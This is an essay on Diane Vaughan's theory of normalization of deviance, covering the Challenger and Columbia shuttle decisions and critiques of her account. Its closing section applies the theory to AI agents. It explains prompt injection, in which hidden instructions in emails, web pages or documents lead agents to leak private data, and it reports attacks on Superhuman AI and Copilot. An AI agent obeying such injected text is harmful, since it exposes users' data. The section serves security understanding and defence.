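# Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance and its use in debates about AI lab safety

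## Who Diane Vaughan is and how she explains the Challenger launch

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group repeatedly reinterprets signs of danger as acceptable, until what outsiders would call deviant becomes its normal standard. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the Space Shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with rocket seals that had a long record of damage. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died. Safety specialists in aviation and medicine have since adopted the term, as have writers on artificial intelligence, who ask whether the companies that build the most capable AI models are getting used to warning signs in the same way.

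Vaughan's *Curriculum vitae* (2021) lists a doctorate from Ohio State University in 1979, a post at Boston College from 1984 and a professorship at Columbia University from 2005. Much of her work concerns how things go wrong gradually. *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior* (1983) is about corporate misconduct, *Uncoupling* (1986) is about how couples separate, and *Dead Reckoning* (2021) is about air traffic control. Her book on Challenger won the Rachel Carson Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science, which she dates to 1997. In 2003 she joined the staff of the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia.

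### The joint and the night before the launch

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, each built from steel cases stacked end to end. At each joint, the rim of one case fit into a slot in the rim of the next, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas from the burning fuel away from the rings. The primary ring held the pressure, and the secondary ring was a backup. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, concluded that the seals in one joint of the right booster failed and let hot gas through.

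Trouble with the joint went back to 1977, when the two rims bent apart instead of together in a pressure test, by up to 0.052 inch, so that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. Marshall's managers accepted this only in December 1982, when they reclassified the joint as a part that had no dependable backup and whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In March 1983 NASA headquarters signed a waiver that let the shuttle keep flying with it. Several managers nevertheless told the Commission that they had still expected the secondary ring to work in all but the worst cases.

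Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rubber O-rings. Yet the Commission's flight table shows erosion, escaped gas or heat marks at an O-ring on 14 of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The coldest of these flights, in January 1985, launched with its O-rings at 53°F. Soot blew past the primary ring in two of its field joints (which crews close at the launch site), and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effect of heat.

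On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was colder than for any previous launch. Thirty-four people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida discussed it by telephone for two hours. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, 2025) gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F, while the Commission's table lists the joint itself at 31°F.

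Looking at all the earlier flights might have helped the engineers. That night the managers compared temperatures only among the flights that had come back with damage, and those flights show no pattern. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and found a clear pattern, with three incidents of damage in twenty flights at 66°F or above and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below.

### The explanation she set out to test

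The Commission's account soon became the accepted one. In this account, managers under schedule pressure heard that the launch was risky, knowingly took the chance, and broke safety rules to fly on time. Vaughan calls such a manager an "amoral calculator", someone who weighs the benefits of breaking a safety rule against the drawbacks and chooses to break it.

She expected to confirm this. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she wanted a case of misconduct by an organization not run for profit, to compare with her cases of corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. Misconduct, as she defined it, required someone to violate a rule. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the three most controversial violations that the Commission had identified against NASA's own procedures. In each case the managers had followed the procedures, so she discarded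 her hypothesis and started over.

Vaughan started over by reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. The Commission had forced NASA to hand over its records, and the National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of them. She also used the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, about 9,000 pages, and obtained the engineering risk assessments for all shuttle launches through a freedom-of-information request. She did not interview the five key NASA managers herself until 1992, when she knew the record well enough to ask them questions the Commission had not. These first interviews lasted four to eight hours each.

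Vaughan found that much of what had looked like recklessness was standard NASA language. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, was astonished to see "acceptable risk" written on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other shuttle parts. A 1981 NASA document explained that because an experimental vehicle always carries some leftover risk, engineers had to state before each flight whether that risk was acceptable. Commission members also misunderstood the word "waive." In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, put a "launch constraint" on the O-ring problem and then waived it for every later flight. Commission members thought he was ignoring a rule, but a NASA waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and that an exception was justified.

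Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, holds that the managers "abided by every NASA launch decision rule", but it is safer to say that they followed nearly every rule. The Commission pointed to a written requirement that launch constraints be reported to the next level of management, and found that the constraint in this case apparently never reached that level.

Vaughan also found that the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the risk assessments for earlier flights and had repeatedly recommended flying, which undercuts the picture of good engineers and bad managers. Of the 15 working engineers on the call, the Commission took public testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. On the schedule, Vaughan notes that those opponents had once brought about a two-month delay, and that NASA could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters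 expected 40 to 50 degrees. Managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could easily have postponed it. Their decision not to is evidence that they thought it was safe, though it doesn't show how hard they had tried to find out.

### Five steps from warning to launch

In the chronology Vaughan saw the same sequence of decisions again and again:

1. A signal of potential danger appears.
2. An official act acknowledges that the risk has gone up.
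3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. A second official act accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

The tenth shuttle flight, which NASA numbered 41-B, went through all five steps. After it landed in February 1984, workers taking apart the left booster found a charred patch on a primary O-ring, about an inch long and 0.03 to 0.05 inch deep. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave the damage a tracking number. In the review that followed, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. On 8 March Marshall recorded the erosion as "not a constraint to future launches", and on 30 March the top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". That flight launched on 6 April and returned with an eroded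 ring in a nozzle joint and heat marks in a field joint.

The decision relied on a margin of 0.005 inch, about five and a half percent of the predicted maximum erosion. Mulloy later told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, while the worst erosion in any field joint had been 0.053 inch, a margin of about 2.4 times. He was measuring from the worst damage so far, but if the next flight may be unlike the previous ones, the margin that matters is the narrower one, measured from the worst damage the engineers thought possible. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, was not convinced by the review and complained in a February 1984 memo that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal.

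For Vaughan the decisive acceptance had come earlier, when the engineers expected no damage, found some, and judged it tolerable. One manager told her that after the first accepted anomaly "you can't go back". The first erosion in flight was that of November 1981, and its paper trail is thin. The Commission found no entry for it in Marshall's tracking system and no mention of it at the top-level review before the next launch, so the official acknowledgement in her second step is hard to see there. The later cases fit her sequence better. They also show how the grounds for flying changed as the damage did:

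| Flight | What came back | Why the next flights went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inch of erosion on a primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and began tests of how workers applied it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Char up to 0.05 inch deep on a field-joint ring | Predicted maximum of 0.090 inch; a ring missing 0.095 inch had sealed |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past two field-joint primary rings; heat effect on a secondary ring | "Limited exposure" to hot gas, and the secondary ring as backup |
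| 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle primary ring that lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; 0.032 inch gone from the secondary | Engineers concluded that the leak test had missed a bad seal, and raised the test pressure |

The last row is the most troubling because the erosion, 0.171 inch, was nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. Mulloy said that the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one had not. He may well have been right, but his explanation preserved the calculation by narrowing the cases to which it applied. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to him that the failure made the analysis of the field joints suspect too.

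### Three causes

The sequence describes how NASA came to accept more damage. Vaughan names three causes to explain why this continued for years, even as staff changed, and says none would have been enough alone.

The first is the production of culture, her phrase for the way a work group builds shared beliefs about acceptable risk through its own repeated decisions. The group relied heavily on precedent. When the top-level review in February 1985 considered the damage from the coldest flight, it was shown a chart that listed the risk as acceptable and cited the review that had followed 41-B a year earlier. That earlier review had answered one question about one charred ring, and its answer was now used to justify accepting hot gas that had got past the ring. Vaughan stresses that managers and engineers made these decisions together.

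Those decisions seemed right because of what she calls the culture of production, the taken-for-granted beliefs about schedule, cost and procedure in the engineering profession and in NASA. NASA had won support for the shuttle in Congress by promising that it would largely pay for itself, which required frequent flights. Engineers expected, from training and experience, to trade safety against cost and time, and saw nothing improper in doing so. A booster manager told her in 1992 that he had spent far more of each day on parachutes than on O-rings. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware.

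The same culture required engineers to back a recommendation with rigorous numbers rather than hunches, a standard NASA had inherited from the Apollo moon programme. As long as the existing numbers supported flight, a worried engineer could not easily halt the schedule to run tests that might have produced different ones.

The third cause, structural secrecy, arises when division of labour, hierarchy and reporting rules keep people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though no one intends to hide it. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol warned in an 18-page analysis that low temperature made gas more likely to blow past a ring. By the time the matter reached headquarters on 21 February, the analysis had been reduced to a one-page chart with no mention of temperature. NASA had designed the review process to be adversarial, but reviewers at each level relied on the level below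 for their engineering and mostly ratified what the project group had already decided. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* (2005) that NASA's internal safety staff could not run independent tests, and that its outside safety panel visited too rarely to catch problems the engineers themselves did not flag.

The Commission saw the same loss of information and blamed the managers who had failed to pass it on. A briefing in August 1985 gives some support to Vaughan's reading. Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters about every case of erosion to date, in what the Commission thought was enough detail to require a fix before the next flight. But they also concluded that flying was safe, and flights continued. Headquarters knew about the damage but did not learn how serious it was.

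### Mixed, weak and routine signals

In hindsight, the damaged O-rings look like a series of warnings of the disaster, but the people working on them encountered each one separately, weeks or months apart, while dealing with other problems. Vaughan classifies the signals by how they looked at the time.

Some warning signs were mixed. After a flight came back with damage, engineers found a cause, which could be as small as a piece of lint on an O-ring, and corrected it. The next few flights came back without damage, so the fix appeared to have worked.

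Other signals were weak, either because they were hard to interpret or because they were tied to conditions that seemed unlikely to return. Her example is the cold flight of January 1985. The vehicle had stood on the pad through three nights of 19 to 20°F, which was extremely rare for Florida, and Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who later fought hardest against the Challenger launch, recalled that there was "no scramble to get temperature data". But Thiokol did run bench tests in early 1985, in which a device squeezed a piece of O-ring and then drew back, as the metal of the joint would. At 100°F the rubber kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. Thiokol reported the result to Marshall in August 1985, yet its presentation there a month later did not mention temperature. The signal was weak partly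 because nobody compared these results with the flight history.

By the middle of 1985, damage to the rings had become routine. Vaughan writes that erosion now occurred on every flight, a slight overstatement, since the Commission's table shows a flight without damage that October. The engineers attributed the erosion to the leak test before launch. They had raised the test's air pressure to be sure that the rings sat properly, and the higher pressure left holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase in pressure, and to 88 percent after the second. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that the company had known the test was having this effect. Because the engineers could explain the erosion, more of it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

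### Conformity rather than corner-cutting

When Vaughan reconstructed the teleconference minute by minute, she found the same three causes. The engineers had to reverse a position they had supported with numbers for years, and this time they had few numbers. By her account, all but two engineers agreed that their analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade. People at each of the three sites did not know what the others were saying off the line. Hierarchy also mattered. One engineer later told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure". Vaughan concludes that although the argument was heated, everyone on the line followed the rules of the workplace, and the limit of acceptable risk moved again.

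Popular versions of Vaughan's idea tend to suggest misbehaviour, which she looked for in the archive and did not find. Panger (2023), in *Redefining Acceptable Risk When the Status Quo is a No Go*, a US Air Force safety article, credits her with a definition in which people "far exceed their own rules" and no longer notice. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a notice of the book on a patient-safety site, recasts structural secrecy as "a tendency toward secrecy within silos". Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, an online summary, is closer to Vaughan when it describes the launch as the product of conformity to norms.

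Normalization of deviance differs from corner-cutting, in which people knowingly break a rule. A mechanic who skips an inspection to finish early knows he is breaking one, and anyone supervising him would see it. After 41-B, the people at Thiokol and Marshall filed the report, did the calculation, ran the test, held the reviews and signed the approval, so a supervisor with a checklist would have found every step completed. The engineers knew that the joint was departing from its design, which was the reason for the review, but they no longer saw such a departure as a reason to stop. An outsider could see this change by comparing the joint of 1985 with the expectations of 1977. After the accident anyone could see it, including the people who made the decisions.

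Vaughan accepts that organizations commit real misconduct, and she thinks the normalization of deviance can help explain it, because people may not see the harm in a practice that those around them treat as normal. If the Challenger managers had knowingly gambled, punishing them would deter future managers. But Vaughan concluded that firing or transferring them would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same budgets and deadlines and inherit the same precedents.

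## Rival explanations of Challenger and what Vaughan's later work added

Two Thiokol employees, Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, give a harsher account of the launch than Vaughan does. Boisjoly was the company's chief expert on the seals, and McDonald was its senior representative at the launch site. Both hold a small number of executives responsible for their actions on the evening before the launch.

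### The case that people were to blame

Thiokol's engineers presented fourteen charts against the launch, and Joe Kilminster, the company's vice president in charge of the boosters, supported them. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", though he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy called the data inconclusive. Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line.

In Boisjoly's account, *Telecon Meeting*, general manager Jerry Mason said, "We have to make a management decision," as soon as the line was on mute. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson tried once more, with a sketch of the joint and photographs of soot from earlier flights, but the managers would not discuss them. Mason asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and nobody answered. He told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his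 management hat. Four executives then voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote.

The executives had no new evidence. In the statement he signed for NASA, Kilminster conceded that the O-rings would be 20°F colder than on the coldest earlier flight, that they would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary ring. As reassurance, he cited the secondary ring and noted that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as on that earlier flight and still seal. He also referred to an "engineering assessment", which Boisjoly calls a lie because the engineers had made none during the break.

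Boisjoly's most serious charge is that NASA reversed the burden of proof. NASA had always required contractors to prove that flying was safe, so inconclusive data should have stopped the launch. That night it required Thiokol to prove that flying was unsafe, and when Thiokol changed its mind, NASA accepted the new answer without a probing question. He blames "intense customer intimidation".

McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), gives a financial motive for Thiokol's decision to recommend launch. According to the philosopher Daniel Little's essay *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), McDonald reports that NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing a large contract for the next batch of motors. Together these could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. McDonald refused to sign the launch recommendation, so his boss, Kilminster, signed it. Little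 concludes that executives at both organizations put business ahead of safety. McDonald was in Florida, however, so he had to reconstruct the break from the memories of people who were in the room.

Stanley Reinartz's decision not to alert the shuttle program manager, one level above him, is also hard to attribute to a group. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall who reported to Reinartz, understood from an earlier call that Thiokol wanted a delay. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had then advised Reinartz to alert the program manager. Reinartz agreed under questioning that the decision not to do so had been his. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

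### How far Vaughan's replies go

In a passage that Little quotes, Vaughan replies that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including Boisjoly and McDonald, never accused anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules and risking lives to keep to the schedule. This is right if read narrowly. Boisjoly calls the decision unethical and irresponsible and describes managers refusing to look at evidence, but he does not suggest that they expected the shuttle to be destroyed. The Commission found that in the reviews earlier that month, neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to believe that the O-ring risk was critical.

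Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan. Bench tests had shown that a ring could keep contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds of ignition. He told the Commission that this was "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", meaning conditions NASA had already flown in. He too had accepted damage to the rings, and objected when NASA proposed to go beyond past experience.

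His charts also weakened his case, because they listed four test motors that had not leaked at 47 to 52°F, below the limit the engineers were proposing. Boisjoly explains that workers had repaired the putty in those motors before firing them, which made them a poor comparison, but a sceptical listener could still call the evidence mixed. Vaughan attributes the burden of proof to the weight of precedent. This explains NASA's reaction better than that of Thiokol's executives, who had just heard the warning from their own staff and had a contract at stake.

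Her answer is weaker on Reinartz. Vaughan complains that the Commission, by calling the problem a "communication failure", implicated individual managers and drew attention away from the organization's structure. But Reinartz had the information, and his deputy had told him to pass it on.

The two sides agree on most of the events: the years of accepted damage, the pressure from schedule and contract, the engineers' advice, and the executives' reversal of it. They also agree that only Boisjoly and Thompson argued during the break. Boisjoly recalls cold stares from the managers, while Vaughan infers that most of the other engineers thought the analysis was weak. The two sides still disagree about what the managers believed and whether the managers should have known better.

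According to Marshall's official history, *Power to Explore*, the Commission believed that managers had known, "or should have known", that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's archive is strong evidence against the claim that they knew, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they should have known, because a manager can complete every required step and still be negligent. In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (1997), the sociologist Peter Meiksins finds the book mostly persuasive but raises a related objection, that treating rule-following as proof of innocence "tends to assume what needs to be proven." He adds that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern before the launch may have been greater than it appeared.

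### Culture or power

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had attributed the launch decision to culture when she should have attributed it to power. Culture consists of shared beliefs, but during the break at Thiokol the engineers and executives disagreed about the launch, and the executives prevailed because they outranked the engineers. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly describes the same use of power over a longer period, writing that Thiokol's management would let nothing interfere with producing and shipping boosters, even as the technical problems grew.

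Vaughan's account includes power but places most of it higher up, with Congress and the White House. They set the budgets and goals that made the schedule so important, and neither had anyone on the pre-launch teleconference. She also faults the Commission for not mentioning the power that managers held over engineers. Meiksins would add the power of a customer over its contractor.

Perrow's objection is strongest for the evening before the launch. It explains much less about the flights from 1981 to 1985, when Thiokol's engineers recommended flying, so nobody had to overrule them.

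The choice between these explanations affects the remedy. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* argues that the law's reliance on punishment to control organizations assumes that people weigh consequences and ignores how they came to want what they want. Boisjoly thought there had been too little punishment. When Thiokol made a point of taking no profit on the redesign, he called this "zero accountability" because the company would make up the money once production resumed. Vaughan and Boisjoly may each be right about different decisions. The threat of a penalty might have persuaded Reinartz to make a telephone call, but it would not have alerted engineers in 1984 to a danger they thought they had measured.

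### Whether such accidents can be prevented

Perrow did not apply his better-known theory, that of normal accidents, to Challenger. It holds that accidents are unavoidable in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Closed valves blocked the backup cooling water, a relief valve stuck open, and an indicator light led operators to think it had shut. Each fault was small, and nobody had foreseen the combination. Challenger was different because a single part failed in a way that engineers had warned about.

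Perrow thought good management could not solve the problem, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and an organization cannot fully have both. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley disagreed. In the 1980s they studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious failures. On a carrier's flight deck they found a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem at hand, regardless of rank. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick argued that such groups stay safe by thinking constantly about how they might fail.

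The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, as high-reliability researchers would expect, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. An alarm meant as a safeguard had created the danger, and Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Perrow gives no rate at which accidents should happen, though, so a long safe period can't refute his theory.

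Vaughan is more hopeful than Perrow. She writes that both shuttle accidents "might have been prevented", because years of warnings gave NASA many chances to intervene. She is less confident than the high-reliability researchers that an organization can fix itself, since much of the pressure comes from outside the organization.

| Theory | What it predicts | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually fail, however well people run them | Simplify the system or build in slack; abandon it if failure would be catastrophic and alternatives exist |
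| High reliability | Organizations that search constantly for failure can run hazardous systems for long periods with few serious accidents | Train continually, add backups, reward people who report errors, let expertise outrank position |
| Vaughan | Accidents follow long periods of accepted warnings, and recur under new staff if the pressures and structure stay the same | Change budgets, goals and structure as well as procedures; make safety staff independent |

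Vaughan and the high-reliability researchers both stress culture but mean different things by it. In a review of the literature on "safety culture", Silbey (2009) notes that sociologists who study disasters, including Perrow and Vaughan, are more sceptical of the term than engineers and managers are. Vaughan argues that culture helped lead NASA's engineers into error even though they worked carefully, and she doubts that an organization can simply replace its culture with a better one.

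### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to Earth, killing its seven crew members. A large piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour, making a hole. On re-entry 16 days later, hot gas entered through it and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

Vaughan (2006) reports in *NASA Revisited* that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. The original design did not allow for such strikes, but the shuttles kept returning with damage that crews could repair, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. Only months before the Columbia accident, it downgraded foam loss from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item". Cameras recorded the strike on Columbia, and engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit,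 but managers refused. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it."

Vaughan testified before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), then joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The board asked why NASA had kept flying with a known foam problem, and why managers had judged the foam strike on Columbia's last flight safe despite their engineers' concerns. Investigators had asked almost the same two questions about Challenger in 1986. The board found a "pattern of acceptance" that tolerated foam strikes without enough engineering justification, and concluded that NASA had never corrected the organizational causes of the Challenger accident.

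NASA changed much after 1986. It transferred the responsible managers or let them retire early, tracked anomalies over time, admitted engineers to every level of the flight reviews and put astronauts into management. The Commission had also called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but safety staff at each center still reported to the center's director and got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other reforms.

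A member of the board investigating the Columbia accident told reporters, "It didn't get fixed last time," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. NASA had flown 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

The repetition at Columbia is good evidence that replacing managers was not enough. It is weaker evidence that culture was the cause, because new managers with the same incentives might have made the same gamble. The refusal to take pictures slightly strengthens the case for culture. Pictures would have required few resources, and a manager who seriously feared for the wing had every reason to want them, so the refusal is consistent with managers thinking the foam was harmless. NASA had never fully applied the structural remedy, so Columbia did not test it.

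Vaughan helped write the board's report, so the board was not an independent check on her theory either. She notes that the last paragraph of her 1996 book predicted another accident, but another accident was likely on almost any theory. Feynman had reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the 88 flights after Challenger was nearly 60 percent. Vaughan deserves credit mainly for predicting the kind of accident that followed, in which a familiar anomaly had come to seem safe.

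A high-reliability researcher could also explain that by pointing out that NASA had stopped worrying about failure. The board used ideas from Perrow and the high-reliability school but found that neither theory fully fit the accident.

### Mistake, misconduct and disaster

Between her two shuttle investigations, Vaughan published "The Dark Side of Organizations" (1999), a review of research on how organizations go wrong. It distinguishes mistakes, misconduct and disasters, which people often confuse after a catastrophe. A mistake is an act or omission at work that has an unexpected bad result, usually with limited harm. Misconduct is breaking a law or rule in pursuit of the organization's goals. A disaster is an event harmful enough to shock the public.

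The size of a disaster can't show whether anyone broke a rule, because misconduct depends on what people did, not on how much harm resulted. In Vaughan's view, Challenger was a mistake that became a disaster. Misconduct can also go on for years without causing a disaster.

According to Psych Safety's *The Dark Side of Organizations*, Vaughan's larger claim is that the structures and pressures that make organizations effective also regularly produce error, rule-breaking and catastrophe. Division of labour, for example, lets specialists do difficult work but also produces structural secrecy. The article organizes other people's findings and doesn't test the claim. If the claim is right, an organization can't simply remove the causes of failure, because it needs many of them to function.

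### Controllers who kept the system safe

In *Dead Reckoning* (2021), Vaughan studied air traffic control, an organization that rarely fails. In the early 2000s she observed and interviewed controllers at four facilities in New England, from a small airport tower to the regional center that handles high-altitude flights. She could watch people make decisions before anyone knew the outcome, which she could not do in her work on Challenger.

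The book's central idea is "system effects", a term she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In a densely connected system, an action in one place has unintended consequences elsewhere, often years later. For example, after President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981, the government had to hire their replacements within a few years, and those replacements later approached retirement together. Jervis also allows that people can interpret a system and respond to it, which makes his view less fatalistic than Perrow's.

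Vaughan found that when new equipment or rules from Washington did not suit local traffic, air traffic controllers routinely worked out their own adjustments, and these often kept the system safe. On 11 September 2001, controllers across the country were ordered for the first time to land every aircraft in the air, and they landed about 4,500.

Departing from procedure therefore does not always make disaster more likely. The controllers changed their methods but kept the same basic standard, the minimum distance between aircraft, whereas people at NASA followed procedures while the amount of damage they considered acceptable kept changing. Controllers also see within minutes whether an adjustment has worked. The booster engineers had to wait for the hardware to come back, and even then they could mistake a damaged ring that had held for a success.

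### Cases picked after a disaster

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and chemical plants. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 papers on high-risk industries, selected from 147 found in four databases. The most common themes included production pressure, culture, a growing tolerance of risk and a lack of bad consequences. Of the 14 healthcare papers, 11 discussed production pressure but only three discussed tolerance of risk, compared with eight of nine in the energy and process industries.

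Sedlar and colleagues describe people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures without harm, such as clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors early to save time. This is closer to corner-cutting than to what Vaughan found at NASA, so evidence that such shortcuts spread may have little bearing on her theory.

The evidence is also thin. Most of the papers are conceptual or rely on accident reports and case studies, and by the review's count, 21 used secondary data. A single researcher coded all 33, and nobody has tested the model built from them in the review. A few of the papers draw on observation of ordinary work. For one, researchers rode with train drivers and interviewed them. They found that on some journeys the drivers passed caution signals the whole way, so a warning no longer stood out.

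Accident reports have a deeper problem, because investigators choose the case after they know how it ended. They can trace the part that failed back through the records and find the moments when people accepted an anomaly. To learn whether accepting anomalies leads to disaster, they would also have to study organizations that accepted them and had no disaster. Suppose investigators would find accepted anomalies in 95 percent of organizations that suffer a disaster and in 90 percent of those that do not. Finding them in an organization should then raise the estimated odds of disaster by only about 6 percent.

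Vaughan reduces hindsight bias by reconstructing each decision, but she still chose to study the O-rings because they failed. By her own account, many shuttle parts had anomalies on every mission, and most of these anomalies never destroyed a vehicle.

Vaughan offers one comparison within NASA. When engineers found a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, a clear threat to the vehicle, NASA stopped flying until it had fixed the problem. Under the same pressure to launch, it kept flying with O-ring erosion and foam strikes, which were ambiguous and which the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

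## The argument that AI agents are trusted because nothing has gone wrong yet

Johann Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on 4 December 2025, applies Vaughan's term to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending email. Rehberger, a security researcher who looks for ways to attack such products, argues that the companies that sell and use them have come to trust them largely because little has gone badly wrong so far.

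### From unreliable output to dropped checks

Rehberger's starting premise is that a language model's output is unreliable. A model can respond differently to the same request, and it does not consistently follow its instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the model reads so that the model acts against its user's interest.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model receives the user's request in the same stream of text as the web page or email it is working on, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from anyone else's. If a page contains a claim that the user wants private data sent to a certain address, the model may well send it. The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out.

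Vendors let the output of AI agents trigger actions that matter. Most runs go well, so vendors and their customers relax, and some stop having a person check what the agent does because "it worked last time". They come to treat the absence of a successful attack as evidence that the system is secure.

Some vendors document the danger in their own products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks each action in place of the user. Anthropic warns in the documentation that this model "may still allow some risky actions". ChatGPT has a setting called Lockdown Mode that limits what data can leave, but according to OpenAI's help page, injected instructions can still reach the model. Willison infers from this setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults do not reliably stop a determined data thief. Such warnings resemble the waiver NASA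 signed for the booster joint, because they record that someone knew of a hazard and went ahead.

Rehberger's remedies are based on the assumption that an agent will sooner or later do the wrong thing. In August 2026 he advised people to run unattended coding agents inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. He also recommended restricting the agent's network access, monitoring it, and keeping passwords and login keys where it can't get them.

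### A prediction that kept failing

Six days after the essay appeared, Willison (2025) linked it to a worry of his own in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of it causing real economic harm.

In January 2026 Willison predicted that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026), he included himself among the people taking the risk. He ran his agents "practically as root", with almost complete control of his computer, and each time nothing went wrong he thought, "oh, it's fine". He also admitted that he had been predicting a major prompt injection attack every six months and that it had never happened. He had discussed one such prediction, of a major breach within six months, in August 2025.

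Researchers demonstrated several attacks on AI agents in 2026. In January they showed that a single malicious email could make the assistant Superhuman AI send an attacker the contents of dozens of other emails. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Also in July, Håkon Måløy described hidden instructions in a Word document that Microsoft's Copilot could copy into new documents, which then spread them further. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix but, according to Willison, still had none that covered the whole class of attack.

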